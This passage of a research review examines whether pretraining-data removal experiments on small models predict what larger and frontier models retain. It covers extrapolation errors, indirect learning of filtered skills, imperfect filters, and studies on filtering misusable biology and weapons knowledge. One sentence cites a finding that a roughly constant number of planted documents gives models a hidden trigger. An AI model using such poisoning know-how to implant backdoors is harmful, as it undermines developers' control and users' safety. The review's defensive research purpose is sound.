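| Share of targets kept | Predicted shift | Measured shift |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.71 | −0.73 |
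| 10% | −1.27 | −1.32 |
| 3% | −1.75 | −1.88 |
| 1% | −2.02 | −2.12 |

All four predictions are slightly too small, but the overall error is only 0.089 logits. Leaving out τ, and so assuming that the rest of the data contributes nothing to the skill, would have raised the error to 1.59 logits.

Using a separate τ for each position made the predictions worse, with errors of 0.20 logits for the smaller models and 0.32 for the larger ones. This conflicts with the derivation, which implies that each position should have its own τ and that using separate values should improve the predictions. The formula seems to summarize many positions well, but that does not establish that models combine their training targets in this way.

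These tests fill in the fractions between two models of the same size. To predict larger models, the researchers fitted τ and the combined score's sensitivity on small ones, then applied the resulting shift to the larger model's own full-data curve. For sizes, fractions and learning-rate schedules left out of the fit, the typical errors were 0.026 to 0.040 logits. A fit on models of up to 431 million parameters also predicted the results for two larger models that kept 10% of the targets, one with 1.28 billion parameters and one with 3.0 billion.

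Such a prediction starts from a large model already trained on the full dataset. For a model that doesn't exist yet, researchers also have to forecast the full-data score, and the error in that forecast adds to the error in the predicted shift.

### Predictions for models with 7 billion parameters

For web text, Marosi and Antal calibrated the effect of thinning on models of 60 million to 1 billion parameters and predicted the delays of six skills at 7 billion parameters. The skills included closing brackets, continuing a count, choosing between "is" and "are", and naming the capital of a country. Between 5% and 30% of the relevant targets were kept. The predicted delays were off by an average of 0.058 nats over three seeds. The same test gave errors of 0.067 nats at 300 million parameters and 0.063 at 1 billion, so the predictions did not become less accurate with size.

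This is the best evidence so far that small models can predict the size of a removal effect in a much larger one, but it covers only partial withholding. The researchers fitted these delays as a straight line in ln f, which is undefined at f = 0, so a developer who wants to remove a subject completely can't use that line.

The 7-billion-parameter models also trained on less than 4 billion tokens, under one token per parameter. That is about 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations, or one three-millionth of the largest known training run. The smaller models had already covered much of the same range of background loss. The prediction extrapolates far in parameter count but not in general progress, which is what lowers τ.

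A separate experiment tested the log-odds formula itself at 7 billion parameters. When 30% of the targets for capital cities were kept, the formula's prediction differed from the measured shift by 0.14 logits, less than half the difference between the two seeds. Without τ, the error would have been 0.61 logits. But in one seed the error grew to 0.25 logits at the lowest background losses, where ln f alone would have been closer.

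### Skills the formula predicted badly

The formula worked without fitted constants for two skills, king safety and capital cities. For six others, Marosi and Antal compared the formula's errors with those of a version in which they fitted both the sensitivity and τ at each background loss. The models all had 9.7 million parameters, and the errors are in logits.

| Skill | Nothing fitted | Two constants fitted |
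|---|---|---|
| Choosing "is" or "are" in web text | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Finding the only legal move in Othello | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Closing a branch in a molecule | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Passing in Othello when no move is legal | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Closing a ring in a molecule | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Closing a nested bracket with the right type | 1.71 | 0.39 |

An error of 1.71 logits is more than a fivefold error in the odds. The formula predicted a much smaller loss on the brackets than the models showed, possibly because its derivation assumes that thinning does not change which positions a model treats as equivalent. To close nested brackets, a model has to keep track of which ones are open, and with too few targets it may never learn to do so.

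The formula also underestimated the loss, by 0.24 to 0.50 logits, for three skills in which the withheld model had no ability. This error is on the safe side for a developer who wants to remove a skill. For two skills in which the withheld model had some ability, the formula overestimated the loss by 0.22 to 0.23 logits, which is more dangerous because the model keeps more of the skill than predicted. Work on a new skill will probably require training models at several fractions and fitting the constants.

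### Withheld skills return with less data

Marosi and Antal also measured how much training a withheld model needs once the targets return, as a share of the tokens a new model of the same size needs to reach the same score from scratch. In chess, the most advanced withheld models needed at most 0.10–0.78%. Counting 50 preparatory steps, which contained none of the returned targets, raises this to 3.1–7.5%.

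To check whether a trained model would learn any new rule quickly, the researchers scrambled the labels of the correct moves. This created a rule that was as hard to learn from scratch as the real one but no longer matched the chess. The models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn the scrambled rule, so most of what they had learned from the other moves was useful only for the real rule.

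The withheld model needs fewer tokens to reach the target score as background loss falls, and the number depends on how well a full-data model with the same background loss would score. When the full chess model has only just reached the target score, the withheld model needs about 30% of the tokens that a new model needs. When the full model is one logit above that score, the withheld model needs only about 2%. Each logit reduced the tokens needed about tenfold in chess and web text, and fourfold in molecules. Lower background loss therefore widens the gap between the full and withheld models but reduces the tokens needed to close it, as in the medical experiments by Rathi and Radford.

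A filtered model's score is a poor guide to how much data it would need to learn the skill. Among 207 runs that began with scores near the bottom of their range, comparing scores identified which of two runs needed less data 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Comparing the full model's lead over the target score identified it 85% of the time. Two filtered models can fail a test equally badly and still need very different amounts of data to learn the skill.

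The results for capital cities followed the same pattern at 7 billion parameters. Starting from the last three checkpoints, in order of training, one seed reached the target score with 15%, 11% and 1.8% of the tokens required from scratch, and the other with 22%, 12% and 1.1%. Neither seed reached the target score within the budget from three earlier checkpoints.

The researchers also filtered documents about the programming language Rust from a 7-billion-parameter model's training data, reducing them to 3% of their usual share. The model predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for the unfiltered model. After training returned to unfiltered text, the model closed half of this gap within 9.4 million tokens, 2.1% of what the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. That figure is low partly because the filter had missed some Rust code. Including the Rust tokens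 from before the return raises it to 28%.

The filtered model's recovery was half complete as measured by term prediction when it could hardly write any more valid programs than before. Its programs compiled 18% of the time at the start and 20% of the time after 126 million tokens. After 500 million tokens, they compiled 37% of the time, compared with 41% for the unfiltered model.

The researchers removed all Rust, astronomy or Chinese documents from the training data of smaller models, with 20 to 300 million parameters. Eleven of the twelve models then closed half of the resulting gap with 1.9–7.5% of the subject's tokens that a new model would have needed, and this share showed no trend with model size. A single skill clearly takes less to learn as models progress, but the evidence that larger models need a smaller share of tokens for whole subjects is weaker.

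### Fitting, holding out and extrapolating

Few capabilities have a test as exact as the rules of chess, but researchers can apply the same logic to an ordinary removal gap. They train models with and without the removal set at several sizes and fit a curve to the gaps at every size but the largest. They then use the curve to predict the gap at the largest size. If the prediction is close to the measured gap, they refit the curve to all the sizes and extrapolate it to the target model, with an error range.

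Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, recommend testing a few widely spaced model sizes rather than many similar ones. They compared two network designs by fitting curves to results from models with 4 million and 34 million parameters, then checking the curves at 134 million. If training text grows in proportion to model size, one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million, or about 65,000 with 4 million. Small models need many runs because their results depend heavily on the learning rate and other settings. They could not fit a reliable curve with 16 combinations of settings per size, and needed 256 to get an accurate one. In a removal experiment, poor settings may also harm one arm more than the other, so researchers should tune the settings for both.

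Take the invented example from the beginning, with removal gaps of 0.53, 0.89, 1.25 and 1.85 logits at 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion parameters. The first three rise by 0.36 for each tenfold increase in size, which predicts 1.61 for the fourth. The measured gap is 0.24 larger. Either it is noisy, or the gap is widening faster than a straight line implies. A line through all four points predicts a gap of 2.21 logits at a trillion parameters. If the points scatter at random around a true straight line, the 95% range for a new measurement is

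prediction ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

Each x is the base-10 logarithm of a model's size, x₀ is the value for the target model, and x̄ is the average over the n proxies. The typical distance of the measured gaps from the line, s, is 0.093. With four points, t is 4.30. The range at a trillion parameters is 1.58 to 2.84 logits, so the removal would divide the odds of a correct answer by about 5 to 17. If the target model scored 98% when trained on all the data, it would score between 74% and 91% when trained on the filtered data.

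The last term under the root widens the range as the target gets further from the proxies. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes the same widening for forecasts of loss, and recommends checking the errors for a trend before trusting a fit, since a trend reveals a changing slope. The miss at 100 billion parameters could be an early sign of a changing slope, and the calculated range doesn't allow for that. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) uses conformal prediction, which sets the width of the range from errors on runs left out of the fit. This doesn't require the errors to follow a bell curve, but it still assumes that errors at larger model sizes will resemble those already seen.

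Researchers should fit a scaling law to the gap in loss between the two models, rather than to each model's loss separately. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to published models and tested each on the largest model in its family. The best error they typically obtained was about 4% of the loss. For a loss of 2.5 nats, that is an error of 0.1 nats, which is as large as many of the gaps caused by removing data. Much of this error is probably common to both models and cancels when researchers subtract one loss from the other at each size before fitting.

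Extrapolating further made the errors much larger. Using some constants from earlier work, Choshen and colleagues mispredicted the loss of the 175-billion-parameter OPT model by 15% when they extrapolated from 30 billion parameters, and by 37% when they extrapolated from 8.7 billion. Including intermediate checkpoints from each training run improved their fits considerably, provided they discarded those from about the first tenth of the run. In a removal experiment, researchers can also use such checkpoints to measure how the gap changes with background loss.

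The loss that would remain with unlimited size and data is hard to estimate from a fitted curve, so comparing two curves' limits is unreliable. Lourie and colleagues fitted the same curve to several independent sets of 128 runs. The fits agreed near the data, but their estimates of the limit varied greatly. In the comparison of network designs, the design predicted to do better eventually depended on whether the curves were given a common limit or separate ones. A forecast of the final gap between the filtered and unfiltered models has the same problem, since it is mostly the difference between two poorly known limits.

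Benchmark accuracy can be predictable for models somewhat larger than those used to make the prediction. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicted it to within 3 points on average, for models trained with up to 6.7 times the compute of those in the fit. A 3-point error is acceptable for planning a large model, but it could hide a small difference in accuracy caused by removing data.

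### Where extrapolation fails

On many tests, performance doesn't follow a smooth curve. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18. On the others, it improved abruptly, got worse, reversed direction or showed no clear trend. Performance on a test of commonsense questions improved smoothly in one set of experiments and irregularly in another, so a curve that fits one group's models may not fit another's.

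Abrupt learning is a particular problem because earlier scores don't show that a jump is coming. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined Pythia models of 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. On a task of continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between two checkpoints. Some of the smallest models never learned the task, while all ten models did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters.

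Removing data can change how often a model learns a skill, not just how well. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, reset the final layer of a Qwen 2.5 model with 500 million parameters, using 80 random seeds, and trained it further on news mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up more than 20% of the text, every run learned to answer in the required format. At 10%, the runs split into two groups, one of which scored close to zero, and the split remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy. At 5%, most runs failed. A model three times the size succeeded in every run at 10%.

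When some runs learn a skill and others don't, an average removal gap would describe none of the models. If half of all runs succeed, three seeds will all succeed or all fail a quarter of the time, and the experiment will then look much more precise than it is. Near a threshold like this, researchers should report the share of runs that learned the skill at each size and the average score of those runs.

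If none of the small models has a measurable score, there is nothing to fit. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics* leaves out runs less than 5 points above chance because they are too noisy, and a skill that appears only above some critical size may leave no usable runs. Measuring the probability a model gives the correct answer helps only up to a point. The withheld molecule model in Marosi and Antal's experiments gave the correct ring-closing digit a probability of 0.0004. Had it been 0.0002, the log odds would have been 0.69 logits lower, but the model would have been useless at the task either way.

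The choice of background text can matter too. When the researchers removed whole molecules containing rings instead of thinning the targets, the skill appeared 0.19 nats earlier if they measured background loss on the same molecules for every model, but 0.05 nats later if they used each model's own kind of training data. Researchers should choose the background text before they see the results and use the same text for every model.

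Even a fit that passes all these checks assumes that corpus support will keep changing as it did in the proxies. Support fell in the chess models, but they covered only one range of background loss. If a larger model's ability to work out the skill from the remaining documents grows faster than the benefit of the skill's own examples, τ will rise and the gap will narrow, and this change may not be detectable in the small models.

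## When the remaining documents still teach the capability

A filtered target model can keep a capability that the filtered proxy lost. It may work out the capability from related documents that nobody meant to remove, or learn it from relevant documents that the filter missed. A proxy can understate both effects, because a small model may be unable to use the related documents and a short training run contains fewer of the missed ones.

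### Chess models that have never seen a check

A filter can be perfect in chess because a program can examine every position. Marosi and Antal trained models with 9.7 million to 163 million parameters only on games without checks, and replayed the training games to confirm that none contained one. Anything these models know about answering a check must therefore come from positions without one.

The filtered models still learned a good deal about replying to check. The researchers stopped new games at the first check and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the legal replies. The filtered models ranked the player's actual reply first in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for models trained on all the replies. Size made little difference in this test, which only covers the choice between legal replies. Telling legal from illegal moves is harder, and in the earlier test with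 pairs of positions the largest model scored 78% and the smallest 65%, although the largest trained on a quarter less text. Some games supplied many of those pairs, and when each game could supply only one, the scores were between 57% and 72%. There was only one run per size, so the amount of improvement is uncertain.

In another experiment, a 64-million-parameter chess model read replies to check but was never trained to predict them. It gave 48% of its probability to moves that were illegal only because the king was in check, compared with 2% for the fully trained model. It could pick a sensible reply from among the legal ones, but it had not learned that a check rules out most other moves.

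Marosi and Antal then trained their smallest check-free model on 3,072 replies to checks by a knight, which a player can't block. In new positions with knight checks, the probability of a legal reply rose from 57% to 90%. In positions where blocking was the only legal reply, that probability fell from 39% to 35%. The remaining data can therefore teach one part of a capability and not another, so researchers should score the parts separately.

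### Grammar learned from related sentences

Linguists have run removal experiments to find out whether a learner needs examples of a grammatical rule. Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models Can Generalize from Indirect Evidence*, wrote 15 filters, each of which removes one kind of construction from Wikipedia text. One filter removes every sentence whose subject contains a prepositional phrase, as in "a sketch of lights doesn't appear". The researchers trained models of about 67 million parameters on the remaining text and tested whether the models gave correct sentences higher probability than incorrect ones. For most constructions, accuracy fell only slightly.

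Accuracy understated the effect of filtering because it measures only how often a model prefers the correct sentence. Filtering generally shrank the difference in probability between correct and incorrect sentences, but where the full model had preferred the correct sentence by a wide margin, the filtered model still preferred it.

Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, traced how models learn phrases like "a beautiful five days", in which "a" unusually goes with a plural noun. The 100-million-word training text contained 2,448 of these phrases, about 0.02% of its utterances. In the test, a model had to prefer the correct phrase to four faulty versions, so guessing would score 6.25%. Models trained on the full text scored about 70%, and models trained without the phrases still scored 47%.

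The researchers then removed more common constructions that might teach the same pattern, such as "a few days" and "five miles is a long way". Removing sentences that treat a quantity as a single thing made unseen phrases of the original kind 36.5% less likely on average, a larger effect than removing a large amount of random text. When the original phrases stayed in the training data, removing the related constructions mattered much less, so the two kinds of evidence are partly redundant.

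Misra and Mahowald had to guess which constructions were related. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, used influence functions to search for them instead. For each of the 15 constructions that Patil and colleagues had filtered, they kept the direct examples, removed the 60,000 most influential other sentences (about 2.5% of the text), and retrained the model. Accuracy fell more than it did after removing similar random sentences, for all 15 constructions and all five sets of starting parameters. The extra drop ranged from 3 to 44 points, with a median of about 12.

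For the five constructions with at least 60,000 direct examples, removing the influential related sentences did more harm than removing the same number of direct examples. The comparison isn't quite even, because the researchers picked the related sentences for their influence and the direct ones at random. They also retrained from the same starting parameters as the model that supplied the ranking, so the effect may be weaker in other models. Still, a filter built around direct examples would leave all of the related sentences in. Many of them shared part of the construction's structure. For example, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" helped with a more complicated use of "themselves".

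*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) found that removing direct examples had no consistent effect across constructions and network designs. After some removals, models even seemed to learn question formation better. One suggested reason is that the removed sentences were complex, which left simpler text to learn from.

All of these models are small, so even a small proxy can work out a good deal of grammar. Experiments by Sindlinger and colleagues give some idea of what happens with more training. For words such as "anymore", filtering lowered accuracy by 16 points in a model trained on 68 million tokens and by 32 points in a larger one trained on 5.6 billion. Accuracy after filtering still rose from 18% in the smaller model to 54% in the larger one, but that is only a change from usually preferring the wrong sentence to roughly guessing.

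### Invented words

Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, reached a less favourable conclusion by adding sentences instead of removing them. They inserted invented words into 16 million words of Wikipedia text, with up to 100 examples of each invented word, and tested seven grammatical rules. Models generally learned a word's grammar when the training examples were identical to the correct test sentences. When the examples had the same structure but different surrounding words, the models learned the grammar for only about half of the rules. When the structure differed too, they rarely learned it. For example, a model that had read that an invented person "judges her work" usually failed to choose "has devoted herself" over "has devoted himself" for that person.

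Indirect learning seems to work when a model can connect the missing material to a lot of what it already knows, and to fail when the material is isolated, which would explain why the results differ. After a construction has been filtered out, a model still has many thousands of sentences about the ordinary words in it. Oba and colleagues' models had at most 100 sentences about each invented word and no other clue to what it was, because the words were arbitrary tags without endings. In a follow-up with more natural invented words that took a plural "s", models scored 81–91% on three of the rules before seeing any examples. A new laboratory technique built from standard steps resembles the filtered constructions, while an arbitrary serial number resembles the arbitrary tags.

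### Facts learned in another language

A filter that works in one language may leave the same facts in another. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, measured how much knowledge carries over between languages. They continued training a 572-million-parameter English model on 60 billion tokens of Persian, with some English mixed in to prevent forgetting. They removed information about 500 facts from the Persian text, then tested whether the model could choose the right answer in Persian from five plausible ones.

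| Persian training text | Persian accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 26.0% |
| Everything | 46.6% |
| Without sentences naming both subject and answer | 40.0% |
| Without any sentence naming the subject | 32.4% |
| Without a similar amount of unrelated text | 47.2% |

Persian training raised accuracy by 20.6 points, and 14.2 of those points disappeared when the model never saw the subject's name in Persian. At most, the remaining 6.4 points came from English, and some of them may reflect a better general grasp of Persian. Transfer also varied by subject. Of the facts the strictly filtered model knew in English, it answered 41.5% correctly in Persian when the subject was globally famous but only 25.0% when the subject was Persian. The Persian subjects were much rarer in the English text, with a median of 284 mentions compared with 196,000 for the globally famous ones.

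The middle rows of the table suggest that narrow filters can leave facts learnable. Even after sentences naming both the subject and the answer were deleted, the model could apparently still connect the two across neighbouring sentences. It got 30% of facts right in Persian even when it got them wrong in English, so transfer from English is an unlikely explanation.

Oji and colleagues trained only one size of model. They cite earlier work in which larger models knew more facts but weren't much better at transferring them between languages, although that work did not control the training data. English and Persian also use different scripts, and transfer may be easier between languages that share one.

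### Scattered hints and model size

The strongest demonstration of learning from hints used larger models. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements about the distances between known cities and a place with a meaningless name, such as "City 50337". All the known cities in these statements were at least 2,000 kilometres away, and no single statement identified the place. After about 5,000 statements per place, the models could often say which country it was in and what people eat there, with accuracy well above chance.

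Models were much worse at this inference when they read up to 200 of the statements in a prompt, so the fine-tuned models probably made it during training. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four kinds of task the researchers compared them on. But performance was unreliable, and GPT-3.5 failed to learn some simple mathematical functions from examples of their inputs and outputs.

The comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is old and cannot isolate the effect of size, because the models differ in other ways too. Later experiments gave mixed results. Chan and colleagues found that only the 13-billion and 32-billion-parameter models learned to compare countries' areas from ordinary text, which suggests that size helps. But in Sobotka and colleagues' experiments with invented categories, larger models generalized less readily. The hints about City 50337 were far more plentiful and uniform than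 the traces a filter would leave in real text. Nobody has yet measured how well models of different sizes recover a removed fact from natural hints in pretraining data.

### What a filter misses in a larger corpus

Even if a filter misses the same fraction of relevant documents at every scale, the number it misses grows with the training data. Suppose 10 documents per billion tokens discuss a capability, and a filter catches 99% of them. A proxy model's dataset of 20 billion tokens would contain 200 such documents before filtering and 2 after. A target model's dataset of 20 trillion tokens would contain 200,000 before filtering and 2,000 after.

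| Share caught | Left in 20 billion tokens | Left in 20 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 20,000 |
| 99% | 2 | 2,000 |
| 99.9% | 0.2 on average | 200 |

If the filter misses documents independently, about one in seven such proxies would contain no missed documents at a 99% catch rate, and four in five would contain none at 99.9%. A proxy with no missed documents shows the effect of a perfect filter, which the target model will not have.

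A figure of 99% may be optimistic. Marosi and Antal used a simple classifier to filter subjects from web text. However strictly they set it, it let through at least 10% of the astronomy text, 3% of the text about the programming language Rust and 1% of the Chinese text. To get below these levels, they also had to remove documents using the reference labels they had made to check the classifier.

Replacing what the filter removes can add to the problem, because the replacement text has to pass through the same imperfect filter. If a share p of documents is relevant and the filter catches a share γ of them, their frequency after replacement, relative to the original, is

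f = (1 − γ) / (1 − pγ)

If a filter removes a fraction γ of the documents on a rare subject, the subject's frequency in the remaining text is almost exactly 1 − γ times its original frequency. But about 94% of the chess games contain a check, so a filter that catches 99% of those games leaves replies to check at 15% of their original frequency. Medical pages make up 18% of the text, so catching 99% of them would leave them at 1.2% of their original frequency.

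It is also hard to measure how much a filter misses. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the filtered text in the example has one relevant document in 10 million, so reading a random sample would almost certainly turn up nothing. Testing the filter on known relevant documents is more practical, but it takes many of them. Misra and Mahowald's search caught 17 of 18 phrases in their final check, and a sample that small is consistent with a true rate from 73% to nearly 100%. To support a claim of 99%, a filter would have to catch about 300 known examples without a miss. Those examples should not come from the search that produced the filter, because they would leave out the kinds of document that the search overlooks.

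When Sindlinger and colleagues filtered out sentences like "There are few cars", accuracy fell by 23 points in a model trained on 68 million tokens, but by only 10 points in one trained on 130 million. They suspect that the filter missed some examples and that the construction is easy enough to learn from those.

### Whether the number or the share matters

In the example, the filtered training data for both the proxy and the target has one relevant document per 10 billion tokens. If this share determined what a model learns, the proxy's result would carry over to the target. If a model instead needed a certain number of documents, say 100, the proxy's 2 would be far too few, while the target's 2,000 would be more than enough.

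Gu and colleagues' experiments with invented biographies support the idea that a text's share of the training data matters, because small models learned almost nothing below a certain share, however often the text was repeated. But the required share fell as models grew. A model with 1,000 times the parameters could learn facts roughly 2,800 times as rare, if the trend they measured held at that scale. The same share may therefore teach a large model more than a small one. Souly and colleagues (2025) found that the number of planted documents needed to give a model a hidden trigger stayed roughly constant as models and their training data grew. A trigger is much simpler than most capabilities, so the number needed to teach a capability may change with scale.

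Huang and colleagues' work on rare tasks suggests a way to combine these findings. Their narrow networks forgot each rare example before the next arrived, while wide networks retained enough from each one for learning to accumulate. If language models behave similarly, learning the capability depends mainly on the remaining documents' share of the training data in the small proxy model, but on their number in the larger target model. Experiments on the proxy would then overstate how well the filter works on the target.

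The removal gap may not show that the remaining documents still teach the capability. At both sizes, the filtered model is trained on 1% of the relevant documents that the full model is trained on, and in Marosi and Antal's formula the drop in log odds depends on that percentage and on corpus support. The target's gap could therefore be as wide as the proxy's or wider, even though the filtered target performs better in absolute terms because it learns from 1,000 times as many documents that the filter missed.

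### Removing related material in stages

Researchers can find out how much a model infers from related text by removing documents in stages. They first remove the documents that teach the capability directly, then the most closely related material as well, then more distant material. After each stage, they retrain the model and compare it with a control retrained after removing random documents instead. They should remove related material only along with the direct examples, because it can matter less while those examples are still in the training data.

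If a wider removal reduces the capability further only in the larger models, as happened with viral proteins, the target model will probably use material that none of the proxies could. If the wider removal has the same added effect at every size, the target is less likely to infer unexpectedly much from that material.

Staged removal can weaken other capabilities, because related material usually teaches other things too. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, removing the sentences that supported one construction lowered accuracy on the others by a median of only 0.3 points. For dangerous biology, the related material may be ordinary biology, which the developer wants to keep. The developer can still learn from the experiment how much of the dangerous capability will remain if that material stays in.

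### Planting missed documents

If a capability survives every stage, the filter may have missed some examples. Misra and Mahowald worried that their search had missed some phrases like "a beautiful five days", so they replaced 300 of the known ones with a scrambled version, such as "a five beautiful days". If a few hundred missed phrases were enough to teach a pattern, the models should have become better at the scrambled one, but the results barely changed. Missed phrases are therefore an unlikely explanation for their 47%, although 300 phrases that fit the rest of English could well teach more than 300 that go against it.

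The same method can test whether number or share matters. Researchers plant documents about an invented subject, so that they know exactly how many there are, and vary the count as the proxy and its training data grow:

| Training tokens | Planted documents, same number | Planted documents, same share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 200 | 20 |
| 20 billion | 200 | 200 |
| 200 billion | 200 | 2,000 |

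The 20-billion-token run appears in both columns, so the design needs five runs with planted documents and three without, not counting repeats for seed noise. If the benefit from planting stays constant down the middle column, it depends on the number of planted documents, whereas a constant benefit down the right-hand column means it depends on their share of the training data. If the benefit grows down both columns, larger models learn more from each missed document, and the proxies will understate what the target learns.

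Test scores may not show the whole effect of a few missed documents. When 3% of the replies to check had been left in their training data, Marosi and Antal's chess models later needed only a quarter as much training to regain the skill as when none had been left in. Researchers should therefore also measure how quickly each planted model learns the subject when they train it further.

The planted documents should resemble those the real filter misses. A classifier trained on English textbooks is most likely to miss a forum post, a translation, or two paragraphs in an article about something else. Planting 200 clean textbook pages would test the effect of documents the filter would have caught.

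## How much to claim about a frontier model

Even careful removal experiments use models far smaller than the ones developers want to make claims about. How much anyone can reasonably claim about a frontier model depends on the size of that gap and on whether anyone has tested the result on models closer to the frontier model's size.

### The distance in training compute

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) appears to be the largest removal experiment with a published model size and token count. Training one of its 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens takes about 2.3 × 10²² operations (6 × parameters × tokens). Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or about 22,000 times as many. The three series of experiments that measured removal at several model sizes used even less compute than *Deep Ignorance*.

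| Removed material | Largest model | Training compute | Largest known run, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical text | 1.8 billion parameters | 3.9 × 10²⁰ | 1.3 million |
| Specialist technical subjects | 5 billion | 3.0 × 10²¹ | 170,000 |
| Viral proteins | 3 billion | 5.7 × 10²¹ | 88,000 |
| Biology that could be misused | 6.9 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 22,000 |

The true compute gap is probably larger, because Epoch AI can only count runs whose compute it can estimate. According to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026), OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 processors for 90 to 120 days. If each processor performed an assumed 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, the run used between 8 × 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations, about twice the figure for Grok 4. If frontier compute keeps growing fivefold a year, as Epoch AI has observed since 2020, the gap for a given experiment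 will also grow, from 22,000-fold today to 110,000-fold in a year.

The frontier model in question may be smaller than the world's largest. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ operations in training by the start of 2027. Even a model that only just reaches that threshold takes 4,400 times the training compute of the 6.9-billion-parameter models.

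Most tests of whether small models predict large ones have covered smaller gaps in compute than the gap to the frontier. Khaddaj and colleagues found that the ranking of whole datasets by loss was similar across a 370-fold difference in compute. Multiplying the compute of the 6.9-billion-parameter models by 370 gives 8 × 10²⁴ operations, a sixtieth of the largest known training run. Magnusson and colleagues tested predictions across differences of up to 100,000-fold, but only for choosing between whole datasets on one test of school science. The best test so far of predicting the size of a removal effect went from models of up to 1 billion parameters to models of 7 billion. A claim about a frontier model therefore extrapolates further than anyone has tested this kind of prediction.

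### Biology text and precise knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to protect open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and train further. They used a language model to list telltale terms from 24,453 documents on biology that could be misused. Their strict filter removed every document with two or more of these terms, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of those in the final phase. A milder version used a classifier to keep harmless documents in the final phase, which reduced the share removed there to 5.0%.

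The main test was WMDP-Bio, a set of four-choice questions about knowledge related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, and the researchers had trained their unfiltered model only until it reached about 50%, so they made two harder versions. One leaves out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. The other presents the choices separately and takes the one the model gives the highest probability, adjusted for length, as its answer. On this second version, the filtered models scored at about chance, and they did as well as the unfiltered model on general tests.

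The filtered models also largely withstood 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. In the medical experiments by Glarou and Jaggi, by contrast, filtered models needed only about 100,000 tokens to match an unfiltered model's loss on research articles. The two studies differ in subject and model size, but the main reason for the gap in results is probably that the medical experiments measured recovery only by loss, which can improve long before the knowledge returns.

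The filtered models answered well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt. Filtering had kept them from learning the material but not from using it, so a claim that a filtered model "cannot help" with something is false if the model can search the web.

Filtering has worked less well against toxic language and willingness to comply with harmful requests. Earlier studies found that models trained without toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues retested some of these models and found no consistent resistance to further training. They suggest that filtering works better on precise knowledge, such as a laboratory protocol, because that knowledge comes from a small subset of documents and a model trained without them has no other source for it. A model can pick up a general tendency, such as rudeness,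 from almost anywhere because it requires no precise knowledge.

This is a hypothesis, with some evidence against it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude that filtering a whole scientific field gives durable protection but filtering a niche scientific topic does not. Knowledge of a niche topic is about as precise as any. Corpus support may explain this result better than precision does, because a model can still learn most of a narrow topic from the rest of its field. If so, removing one technique while keeping the surrounding biology should have a weaker effect than O'Brien and colleagues found.

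Their study can't show how the effect changes with scale, because all the models were the same size. They also point out that their models are weaker than other open models of similar size. When the filtered model scores at chance and the unfiltered one knows only a little, the comparison is good evidence for the direction of the effect, but poor evidence about what filtering would do to a model that knows a great deal.

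### Anthropic's 33% reduction

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe removal experiments at Anthropic on knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, and drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both had the same number of examples. Accuracy on questions from WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They report this as a 33% reduction because guessing already scores 25%:

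(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

The removal gap is 2.9 points, about a third of the unfiltered model's small advantage over guessing. That fraction is imprecise because the advantage is so small and each score has a margin of ±0.4 points. If that margin is a standard error, the 95% range for the reduction is about 22% to 44%. The range could be wider, since Chen and colleagues do not say whether the margin includes variation between random seeds, and their headline figure is for one of several filtering thresholds they tried.

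They describe the model's size only as "medium" and don't state its number of parameters, how many tokens it was trained on, or how much data the filter removed. Nobody outside the company can therefore calculate how far the model is from the frontier or compare the filter with the one that O'Brien and colleagues used. The model also seems to have hardly acquired the knowledge in question, since it scored 33.7% without filtering. If so, filtering could lower its score much less than it would lower a stronger model's.

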